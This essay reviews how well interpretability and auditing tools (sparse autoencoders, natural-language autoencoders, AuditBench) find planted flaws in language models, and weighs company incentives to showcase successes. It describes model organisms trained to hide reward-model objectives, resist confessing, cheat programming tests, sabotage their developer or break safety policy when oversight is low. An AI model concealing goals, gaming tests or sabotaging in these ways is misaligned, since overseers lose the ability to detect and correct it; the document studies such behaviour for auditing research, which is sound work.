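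In a comment on the forum version of the announcement, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, called the test fair and wrote that the result had lowered his opinion of the tools' usefulness and reliability. But he had never expected the tools to do best on this kind of test. He is most hopeful about questions that are hard to answer from behaviour alone, such as whether a model refrained from seriously harming someone only because it suspected it was being tested. To answer that by experiment, researchers would have to build a scenario in which the model believes it could really kill a person. Another of his examples is an answer with flaws that the model knows about but that are too subtle for people to notice.

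CHIVE cannot include such cases because all its answers come from editing prompts and counting responses. Marks's point is reasonable, but it leaves the tools untested on the problems where they seem most promising.

### Choosing the baseline

A tool that helps one reader a lot may add nothing for another. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions, so an auditor with access to Opus would not have needed the NLA for these tasks.

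Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar admission about the tests they used to track their NLAs during training. They expect that a language model given the full input would score highly on all of them, so the tests can compare one NLA with another but can't show that NLAs are uniquely useful.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando*, give a mathematical limit on uplift. Suppose an investigator wants to predict a model's answer *Y* to a new input *X*. The investigator already has a transcript *D* and the model's own explanation *V*, and a tool then supplies an output *W*. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

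0 ≤ Acc*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The term *I* is the information the tool's output provides about the answer beyond what the investigator already has. If the output only restates the transcript, *I* is zero, and so is the maximum possible uplift. Denamganaï reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, that a tool can outperform a transcript reader only on questions the transcript does not settle.

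The limit applies to a perfect reader. Qwen3-8B gained from the descriptions because it failed to extract information from the text that Opus could extract. A baseline should use the best reader available to the auditor. Otherwise, the tool may get credit for information that a better reader would have found without it.

Researchers can also test a tool on questions whose answers do not appear in the transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests verbalizers on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, so the tool cannot copy the word from the transcript. This test still needs a baseline, because someone could guess the word from the hints.

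### Problems that no other method can solve

Marks argues that interpretability researchers should validate their findings by using them to solve a problem that no other method can solve, even an artificial one. An illusory finding should fail when somebody relies on it, and a finding that makes a new task possible is unlikely to be trivial. The task must have a goal that doesn't mention interpretability, such as making a model more honest. The other methods must get the same data and access, and they must include the best alternative that exists, which may not be the best one the researchers know of.

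An example from Marks's own work shows how hard this last condition is to meet. He and his colleagues wanted to train a program to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so ordinary training produced a program that detected gender. Their method found the program's gender features and switched them off, and it beat the only alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. He says he will worry that the method is an elaborate way of deleting those words until somebody finds a task where the method succeeds and deletion fails.

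Zhong and colleagues built a test that comes close to Marks's standard. They trained 720 small models, each to make decisions by a hidden rule that used up to four of ten listed facts. For example, a model might agree to break a safety policy only when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. They taught some models to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten decisions, with or without a tool's output, and had to predict others.

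When the models' explanations of their decisions were correct, asking for those explanations gave 81.8% accuracy, and no tool did better. When explanations were missing or false, methods that measure how strongly each part of the input influences the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit.

That is a real improvement over an agent that saw only the ten decisions, but Zhong and colleagues also included a simple baseline that uses no language model. It lists possible rules that fit the ten decisions and decides each new case by a vote among them. For the models with false explanations, the best tool reached 78.7% and the baseline 78.5%. The baseline's designers had an advantage that an auditor would lack, because they knew what form the hidden rules took.

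## How showcased tools did in later tests

A tool's first success shows little about how it will do on the next problem, but researchers often test well-known tools again and readers can follow the results. SAEs have the longest record of later tests. In March 2025, an SAE helped a single researcher solve an auditing game in 90 minutes. Researchers have since tried SAEs on the flawed model from that game, on a practical classification task and on 56 other flawed models.

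### The auditing game of March 2025

The model in that game was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the invented reward-model biases. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains why Marks and his co-authors could be confident about what they had planted. The finished model also acted on the five biases that they had never trained it to act on. Only what the model had learned about reward models links the 52 behaviours, so its objective had to be doing whatever reward models score highly. The model's responses openly described this objective until the researchers trained it not to reveal it.

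Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams won after finding the few training documents that describe the biases, which let them read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team had no access to the training data, and it failed.

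Some of the winners' methods did not require looking at the model's internals. For instance, auditors asked the model to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of a private note for the model to continue, and it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. The researcher who needed only 90 minutes used an SAE to see which features became active when the model read a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", and found one that responded to training documents about the biases.

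The result astonished Anthropic at first, because the SAE seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. The researchers then put the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to the query. The search found the incriminating documents equally well. The SAE did better on a second query, an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. Semantic search returned only other recipes, but some of the SAE features active on the recipe were for reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic concluded that its work so far "doesn't tell us if interpretability provides value for alignment audits in practice".

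A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the game in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay for general readers. Amodei wrote that "multiple blue teams succeeded" and that some of them "productively applied interpretability tools". Both statements are true, and Amodei added that the methods still need to scale. But the essay leaves out the role of the training data, the failure of the team without it, and the search that matched the SAE. Someone who read only the essay would probably think the teams succeeded because of the tools.

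### The same flawed model, tested again

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time, so researchers can run the game many times both with and without a tool. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the team ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. The social media thread announcing the work gave only the 42% figure. Both figures may overstate how well the agent works, since the team had also used this game to develop it.

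Bricken and colleagues named interpretability tools and semantic search as the keys to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with an SAE whose training text included the invented documents about reward models, and failed with an SAE trained without them. An SAE learns features for concepts that come up often in its training text, so the successful one may have worked largely as an elaborate way of searching those documents. A developer can train an SAE on its own model's data, but a flaw that comes from a handful of documents, or from hints scattered over many, might never get a feature.

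For their own test on this model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA on general text without the invented documents. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the game. The NLA did, even for agents without the flawed model's training data. Anthropic reported in its announcement that these agents won 12% to 15% of the time. This is an advance, because no earlier tool had reliably enabled agents to win without the data. Agents with the complete training data also won more often when they had an NLA.

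The NLA gave no benefit in one condition, where agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. These agents searched for something like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than agents who could search all the data, because those agents expected the fault to be in the later stages and spent their time looking there. The NLA would therefore have been of little use to an auditor who knew which part of the data to search.

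The experiment could have favoured the NLA because the team built it from copies of the flawed model, which had already learned about the biases. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the invented Oxford study, although the study appeared nowhere in the NLA's training text. This was a fair choice, since an auditor of a production model could build an NLA in the same way, but it leaves unclear how much of the descriptions came from the activations and how much from what the verbalizer had already learned. Feeding the verbalizer activations from an unflawed Haiku 3.5 would help to settle this, because any mention of the study would then have to come from the verbalizer.

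The other choice was a change to the grading rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports using a rubric that Bricken and colleagues had written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it gave too little credit to auditors who established the model's motive from its internals rather than its training data, so they added a clause crediting that evidence. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until Claude's grades agreed with theirs, and then froze it for all runs. The clause rewards the kind of evidence an NLA produces, and the people who wrote it were testing their own NLA. But an auditor who reaches the right answer deserves credit whatever the route, and agents with an SAE could have benefited from the clause too. Win rates under both versions of the rubric would show how much the clause mattered.

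These rates are also not directly comparable with the three wins out of four in 2025. The human teams had to list the biases, while an agent in 2026 only had to establish that the model contained knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon. The agents also used a different model and different software from Bricken's study.

Even with the NLA, an agent without training data failed about 87% of the time. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would produce at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But the auditor would then have to identify a correct report among the ten without a grader who knows the answer.

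### Google DeepMind's practical test

The auditing game tests a tool on a puzzle that researchers built. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated whether SAEs could help with a task people already need done. The task was detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, including requests disguised by a jailbreak.

The baseline was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and flags the request if the total, **w**·*h* + *b*, is above zero. The probe learns the weights **w** and the constant from labelled examples. The SAE version did too, but it could use only a few SAE features. The team expected this limit to help because a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the examples.

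To check that, they trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some of the examples were harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A single SAE feature could not separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

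The SAEs' features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. The team corrected this before running the comparison. Without the correction, the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without an SAE could expose faulty data about as well.

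The team cut back its basic research on SAEs, citing this result and other groups' failures to make SAEs the best method for steering models or removing knowledge from them. Smith and colleagues accept that any one failure proves little, because nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs. But they argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers would not have such trouble finding tasks where SAEs outperform other methods.

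Marks doubted the choice of task because he thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is. He would have preferred a test in which a person looks at the features and removes the irrelevant ones.

This is a strong objection to the comparison between the linear probe and the 20 features, but a weaker one to another of the team's results. When they trained a linear probe on the activation as rebuilt by the SAE, with no limit on the number of features, it also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar examples. The SAE had apparently lost information about harmful intent that a perfect SAE would have kept.

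### AuditBench

By 2026 researchers had tested most auditing tools on only a few flawed models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56, all based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

The team made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess to it. They taught the behaviour with either transcripts in which a model behaves that way or 40,000 invented documents that describe a model doing so. In the milder training against confession, the model learned to imitate replies that didn't reveal the behaviour. The stricter form also penalised replies in which the model confessed.

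The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the flawed model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It ended by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
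|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model made to write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words put into the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

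The three best tools all involve prompting the model rather than examining its internals. They worked only when a second model supplied many varied prompts, because the agent used the same techniques poorly on its own. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles did better, beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

The tools' performance depended heavily on how the team had trained the flaw into the model. The next table gives the average effect of five tools that read or alter activations: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows the words that an activation from the middle of the model would predict.

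| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Invented documents | Stricter | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stricter | Down 3.8 points |

These tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. The model in the 2025 auditing game had also learned about its biases from invented documents, which may partly explain the success of any tool that did well there. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates a flaw in a future production model, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

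AuditBench also includes a result that would make SAEs look impressive if it were reported alone. One model is sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with only chat, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed them up with questions about policy until the bias emerged. But the full paper shows that SAEs barely helped on average, and that the agent found the same bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with each of three other tools.

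The case is also weaker because this model was one of 12 on which the team had tuned its tools before the main experiment. Luck may have contributed too. If the SAE made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 1 would appear in about 0.8% of comparisons, which gives a rough chance of up to one in three of seeing at least one such gap across 56 models. The record of the agent following up the features makes pure luck less likely, but it doesn't show how the agent would have done on a model the team had not used for tuning.

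Some tools failed even though they produced the right clue. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Other tools misled the agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time on those.

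A more capable agent might make better use of such clues, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow. But in Anthropic's CHIVE experiments, much stronger models gained nothing from the tools they could call.

### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

All these games rely on model organisms, and a planted flaw may differ from one that arises by accident. Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on one narrow subject leaves clear traces in its activations. Wang, Bau and Wallace adapted that group's method in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026) to measure how obvious the traces are. They run the flawed model and the original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and average the difference between their activations over the first five tokens of each passage. They then translate this average into words. If many of the words relate to the planted flaw,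 its training has left traces that show up even on unrelated text.

An auditor could use such a mark to find the flaw without understanding the model deeply. The mark would help much less with a production model. The developer can compare that model with earlier versions, but the difference would reflect everything the model learned in between, and a flaw might be a tiny part of that. Success on narrowly trained models may therefore overstate what a tool would find in an audit before release.

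The error can also go the other way, because training can damage a model and make its flaw harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 of the small models with hidden decision rules from *Pando*, the study in which SAEs and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit. Many of the models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and could no longer give a reason when asked. With the original model's score set at 100%, they scored 85.7% for general chat and 46.7% for how natural their written reasoning looked.

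Wang and colleagues then retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. This restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens's ability to reveal the hidden rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Similarly, in 19 small models with harmless quirks from another study, the logit lens revealed more of a model's quirk the better the model had kept its general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. These are correlations in small models, and the clearest ones concern a single tool, but they are enough to show that a tool's score can depend on how carefully researchers trained the test models.

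One remedy is to blend the flawed model with the original. The blend is (1 − *q*)W₀ + *q*W₁, where W₀ is the original model's weights and W₁ is the flawed model's. Raising *q* from 0 to 1 takes the flaw from absent to full strength, and a researcher can look for a value in between that keeps the flaw but repairs most of the damage. This makes the test model more realistic, but somebody still chose and planted the flaw.

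Another limitation of the games is that almost every model in them is flawed, so an auditor who always reported a problem would almost always be right that there was one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included sound models in its test of the audit that Anthropic runs before releases. A human working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. With only two harmless models, an audit that wrongly accused half of all such models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing. The experiment tested the audit as a whole, so it doesn't measure what any single tool contributed.

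### Potts's defence

Interpretability researchers can fairly complain that this record is too narrow to judge their field by. Christopher Potts of Stanford makes the best general case in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), arguing that studying how networks work has repeatedly led to better networks. In 2013, two researchers used a new way of visualising an image classifier to build one that beat all others. The discovery of the circuits that let language models copy earlier patterns led to improvements in a rival type of model. Close study of how models track word order helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts counts all of this as interpretability, including the informal analysis that engineers do all the time.

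Potts also warns against dismissing whole fields and recommends judging one claim at a time. Neural networks were once widely considered a dead end. To judge whether a model is safe today, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. But the argument for continued investment is that such testing will at some point stop working as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial, and that methods for looking inside models take years to develop. A tool that performs worse than clever prompting in 2026 may therefore still be worth the investment.

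The negative results on SAEs don't undermine most of Potts's defence, because they concern one tool and Potts is defending a field. For the same reason, the defence gives little support to any particular tool. Potts's examples are of researchers who learned something general about networks and used it to design better ones. Trust in a tool meant to reveal why a production model did something odd has to be based on that tool's own track record.

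Potts concedes that interpretability had no success story in safety. In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users extremely. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a tool that looks inside the model. Potts would have been convinced that interpretability could serve safety if such a tool had played a meaningful part. The closest thing to a success since then is probably the case of language switching in Claude Opus 4.6, where researchers followed a tool's output to a real fault in the training data. However, two older models could guess the fault from a description of the behaviour.

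### What to expect of a new tool

NLAs are now roughly where SAEs were in the spring of 2025, with some striking cases and a good result on one flawed model. Simpler methods (semantic search, linear probes and better prompting) went on to match part of the SAEs' showcased success. The same will probably happen with NLAs, and in the auditing game, searching the right part of the training data has already matched part of theirs.

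A new tool's first success also likely depends on a condition that its users can't always meet. The SAE needed training text that contained the incriminating documents. The NLA for the auditing game needed the right layer, and its makers knew from earlier work where to look.

A showcased tool will most likely prove useful, but for a narrower range of tasks than its announcement described. Google DeepMind, for example, kept using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour and check data after it had given up hope that they would transform the field.

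This forecast is based mostly on the history of one tool, and NLAs have already helped agents win without the training data, which SAEs failed to do. AuditBench would be a good next test, since its models and the code for training NLAs are public. If NLAs follow the pattern of the earlier tools, they will help most with models that learned their flaw from documents and had the milder training against confession, and hardly at all with models that learned it from demonstrations and had the stricter training. A clear gain on that last group would be a better reason to trust NLAs than more case studies, because none of the 12 tools in the original experiment raised the agent's success rate there by more than 2.1 points.

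## Commercial and reputational reasons to display successes

People who publish about alignment tools usually gain something when a tool looks good. A showcase incentive is a commercial, reputational or career reason to display a tool's successes. Companies, start-ups, teams and individual researchers gain in different ways, and their incentives are relevant to different decisions about what to publish. It is much harder to establish whether an incentive changes a decision than to identify the incentive.

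### A company that sells trust

A bank that pays to use an AI model can't check how the model reasons, and neither can a shareholder or most regulators. They all rely partly on the developer's reputation, which published safety research can improve. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, argue that a company with a reputation for safe development will probably find it easier to win customers and hire the best people.

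Amodei wrote openly in the 2025 essay that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that put a high value on explanations. Mortgage lending is one example, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. His announcement was partly meant to goad competitors, since he told those who disliked the prospect to invest in interpretability themselves. The essay also set Anthropic a public goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which gives the company another reason to show progress as the date approaches.

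The incentive is less straightforward with governments. Amodei used the promise of interpretability to argue for export controls on chips to China, saying that a lead of a year or two would give the tools time to mature. This argument is stronger if the tools are close to working. But he also argued against requiring companies to scan their models' internals before release because he considered the practice too undeveloped for a law to specify, which is more convincing if the tools are immature. Delaney and colleagues see the same tension, since a company might worry that progress in interpretability will bring burdensome rules, or might hope to cope with such rules better than its rivals.

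Anthropic now has public investors to persuade as well, because on October 26, 2026 it filed to sell them shares. The opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the filing. On November 10 the company began presenting the offer to investors, and it and the selling shareholders hoped to raise up to $64.4 billion, according to Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026).

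Some investment writers link safety research directly to sales. *Meet the Father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic on the investment site Inter Capital, lists "a steady cadence of published safety research" among the things that set Claude apart for regulated industries. This sales pitch shows how people present safety research to investors, but it doesn't show that banks or hospitals choose a model because of it.

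Customers may also be unwilling to pay for every kind of safety. A hospital benefits directly from a model that makes fewer mistakes. But if a model caused a catastrophe, the harm would fall on everyone, including hospitals that had bought from a different company, so a customer has little selfish reason to reward a developer for lowering that risk. This suggests that commercial pressure favours tools relevant to everyday reliability, such as one that explains why a model answers in the wrong language.

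When a company sells trust, the incentive to display successes is most likely to affect what it puts in its announcements. Researchers read the technical paper, while customers and investors are more likely to read the announcement or a news story based on it. The three qualifications missing from Anthropic's account of the macro case disappeared when the announcement was written. One would expect a commercial motive to show there, though writers who simplify research for the public drop qualifications in every field.

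### Start-ups, teams and researchers

A start-up that sells an interpretability tool depends much more on the tool's reputation than Anthropic does. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to the L.A. Times, and customers pay that money for its models. If NLAs turned out to be useless, Anthropic would lose a research programme, while a start-up that sold them could lose its only product.

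A start-up's commercial motive could most easily affect whether it publishes a comparison with a free alternative, such as a linear probe or a careful reading of the transcript. It could also affect which customers' cases appear, since a satisfied customer is more likely to agree to be an example than one who cancelled. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, and a developer's praise for a company it partly owns is not independent.

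Inside a large company, a research team competes with other teams for staff and computing power. Delaney and colleagues expect interpretability to do little for a company's standing with customers, who mostly won't notice it, but they think technical experts can recognise impressive work and may want to join. Amodei's essay includes an invitation to apply for jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, so the readers of a striking case include possible future colleagues. The team chooses which projects to write up and which example to put first, and a solved puzzle advertises its work better than six months of unclear results.

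An alignment researcher at OpenAI wrote in an online discussion that staff there get more credit for putting safety measures into products than for writing papers. The researcher expected fewer promotions for working on the problems they thought most important, and said that colleagues considered it an advantage when safety work made models more capable. Such incentives don't obviously favour showcasing. Staff might not write up a research tool's successes or its failures, because neither would do much to help them get promoted.

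The incentive to show successes can influence when an individual researcher stops testing, since comparison with a stronger baseline might overturn an attractive result. Interpretability research also teaches skills that well-paid engineering jobs require, so a paper can serve as a work sample. One elegant case displays those skills better than a table of failures, even if the table is more useful to the field.

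### What laboratories hold back

Companies also control what their researchers may publish. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that economic incentives may stop AI companies from publicising, or properly investigating, findings that could hurt sales or bring regulation. If they are right, the people best placed to notice a problem in a deployed model have reasons to play it down.

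Most of what outsiders know about the rules comes from journalists and from staff who talk about them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that its researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown especially wary of papers that might help competitors, or that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

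That is the most direct public evidence that commercial interests influence publication at a large laboratory. It comes from former staff and concerns papers about the company's main product. Google DeepMind published a failure of SAEs on Gemma in the same year, but Google gives Gemma away, so the result does little harm to Gemini. A report that a tool had missed something dangerous in Gemini would be a better test of the rules.

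Accounts of how readily OpenAI publishes its safety research conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that it "really should do more to get it out there". The alignment researcher quoted above replied that OpenAI does publish most of its research on extinction risk, and that they had never met resistance to publishing on it. Someone else with experience of the company had met resistance on several projects. Both could be right, since the researcher admitted that they were unusually willing to ignore incentives and had perhaps been lucky.

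A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval had come to require more steps, and that it was much harder to publish a problem "without also publishing a solution". If the same were true of technical work, a paper presenting an improved alignment tool would pass review more easily than one showing that a tool fails, because a finding of failure usually comes without a solution. This would happen even if no reviewer wanted to hide anything.

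Two Anthropic researchers separately gave more favourable accounts. One described a policy of publishing safety research even when it hurts the company commercially, though the company doesn't publish everything. The other said researchers are mostly free to publish, but teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished work at every company.

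Laboratories can also keep successes secret. If a laboratory found a reliable way to stop its models from cheating on programming tests, customers would notice the improvement and competitors would want to copy it, so the laboratory would have a good reason not to publish the method. Delaney and colleagues mention this commercial disadvantage of publishing, and add that publishing some safety techniques would help attackers evade them. They consider interpretability comparatively unproblematic to publish.

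Companies benefit most from publicizing tools that improve their reputation and reveal little, and from concealing tools that improve their products. The tools in public success stories may therefore not be the most useful ones that companies have. Anthropic's public release of NLAs for open models suggests that it didn't regard them as a trade secret. The release is good for science and also helps outsiders find the tool's faults.

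### Two counts of company research

Delaney and colleagues tried to measure where companies direct their published safety research. They collected papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and kept the 80 that dealt with preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They sorted each paper into one of eleven areas and then asked how each area might serve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. These are the four largest areas and two much smaller ones:

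| Research area | Papers | What companies might gain, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots and fewer offensive replies |
| Interpretability | 19 | Recruits, readiness for rules on explanation, indirect help with model design |
| Robustness | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures, entry into high-stakes markets |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Credible claims of safety, influence over the tests that regulators adopt |
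| Power-seeking | 3 | Little at present, and possible limits on products |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little, now or later |

The pattern fits the idea that companies publish most where they gain most. But this interpretation depends on a qualitative judgement about incentives, which Delaney and colleagues made alongside the count. They also deliberately left the values of companies and their staff out of the analysis. For interpretability, they suggest that these values may explain more than general incentives do, because Anthropic wrote most of the papers (12 of 17, a total that seems to predate a correction to their dataset).

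The contrast between the second row and the last matters for judging success stories. Researchers test tools on model organisms, but Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on model organisms, compared with nineteen on interpretability. This imbalance did not require anyone to suppress failures. If researchers build many tools and few tests, most tools will have a showcase example but no track record. The situation has improved since 2024, with auditing games and AuditBench.

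Delaney and colleagues also warn that a company that designs its own safety evaluations may make them look rigorous but easy to pass. Paying an outside organisation to design them only partly solves this, because companies may prefer to hire organisations with easier tests. Anyone who builds a tool and also picks the test for it faces a similar temptation. The NLA team, for example, was in this position when it adjusted the grading rubric before its auditing game.

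In a broader survey, Strauss and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025. Universities produced 795 of them, and five large companies produced 383. The companies' research increasingly focused on training models and testing them before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with what Strauss and colleagues call high-stakes matters in everyday use, including misinformation, persuasion, and medical or financial advice.

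Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of this neglect. But the figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6%. Academics have less access to data on how people use the models, which could explain their low figure. Strauss and colleagues consider this limited access a serious problem in itself. Even so, the figures for companies and universities are too close to show that the profit motive keeps companies away from these subjects.

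Strauss and colleagues single out Anthropic for promoting its interpretability work without a proportionate effort to study safeguards in use, while criminals were using Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. They learned of these crimes from Anthropic's own misuse report, so the example also shows the company publishing unflattering information.

Neither study can show whether companies hide their tools' failures. Both classify published papers by subject, so favorable and unfavorable evaluations of a tool fall into the same category. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that excluding unpublished research is potentially a significant limitation.

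### Is interpretability popular because it serves companies?

Some people who worry about advanced AI think companies favour interpretability for the wrong reasons. They argue that seeing inside a model helps a company find inefficiencies and build more powerful models, and that idealistic researchers do this work believing they are making AI safer. Critics point to a new model design, intended to process long texts more efficiently, that drew on interpretability research. Potts cites the same kind of example to defend the field.

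The OpenAI researcher disagrees, and doubts that interpretability has yet made any major difference to what models can do. The researcher argues that training with human feedback would be far more attractive to companies that wanted safety research to improve their products. The researcher thinks interpretability is popular because it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, whereas much of the work that might control a very powerful AI is vague and demoralising, but still criticises the field for working where progress is easy to see.

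Others offer an explanation in between, that interpretability research helps companies recruit. Companies can easily judge a young interpretability researcher's engineering skills, and the researcher can later move to a better-paid job building models. On this account, commercial interests affect the supply of researchers even if no executive expects the research to earn money. People who know these companies well disagree about whether the companies fund internships for this purpose.

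The only data on this dispute are the counts of papers, which fit all the explanations. Interpretability's 24% share of the 80 papers could reflect profit, Anthropic's history or researchers' enjoyment of tractable problems. That enjoyment would affect what readers see even without commercial pressure, because researchers drawn to problems with quick, clear feedback will tend to study behaviour that the tools can explain, and will produce attractive cases as a result.

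### From motive to bias

A motive to display successes makes selective publication more likely, but it doesn't show how much selection took place. Suppose a tool helps in a share *r* of investigations, and a team publishes a share *s* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures. The share of successes among the published results is then

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

If the team is as likely to publish a failure as a success, readers see the true success rate. If the tool helps a quarter of the time and the team is three times as likely to publish a success as a failure, half of the published results will be successes. If the team is ten times as likely to publish a success, the share is 77%.

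Researchers in the Stanford study of survey experiments, who were not selling a product, published strong results about three times as often as null ones. The same ratio at an AI company would not be evidence of commercial distortion, because ordinary research habits can produce it. The commercial effect would be the amount by which the company's ratio exceeds that of similar researchers with no product to sell. Nobody has measured either ratio for alignment tools.

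A publisher's motive is also not enough reason to dismiss its results. Strauss and colleagues belong to a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, and they conclude that companies should disclose more. Dismissing their figures for that reason would be a mistake, since they released their data and code and anyone can check them. A company's success story shouldn't be dismissed for motive alone either, but outsiders usually can't check a claim about a production model. Motive matters most when readers have to rely on the publisher's word.

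Companies sometimes publish unfavorable findings about their own tools. Anthropic disclosed that semantic search had matched its SAE and that NLAs gave no uplift in the CHIVE test, and its announcement of NLAs included a prominent warning about errors. The incentive to display successes therefore does not control everything a company publishes.

These admissions did fairly little damage, though, because no customer was paying for an SAE and Anthropic could move on to NLAs. It would be more damaging to admit that a tool had failed on a model the company was about to release, and that the case for releasing the model had depended on the tool.

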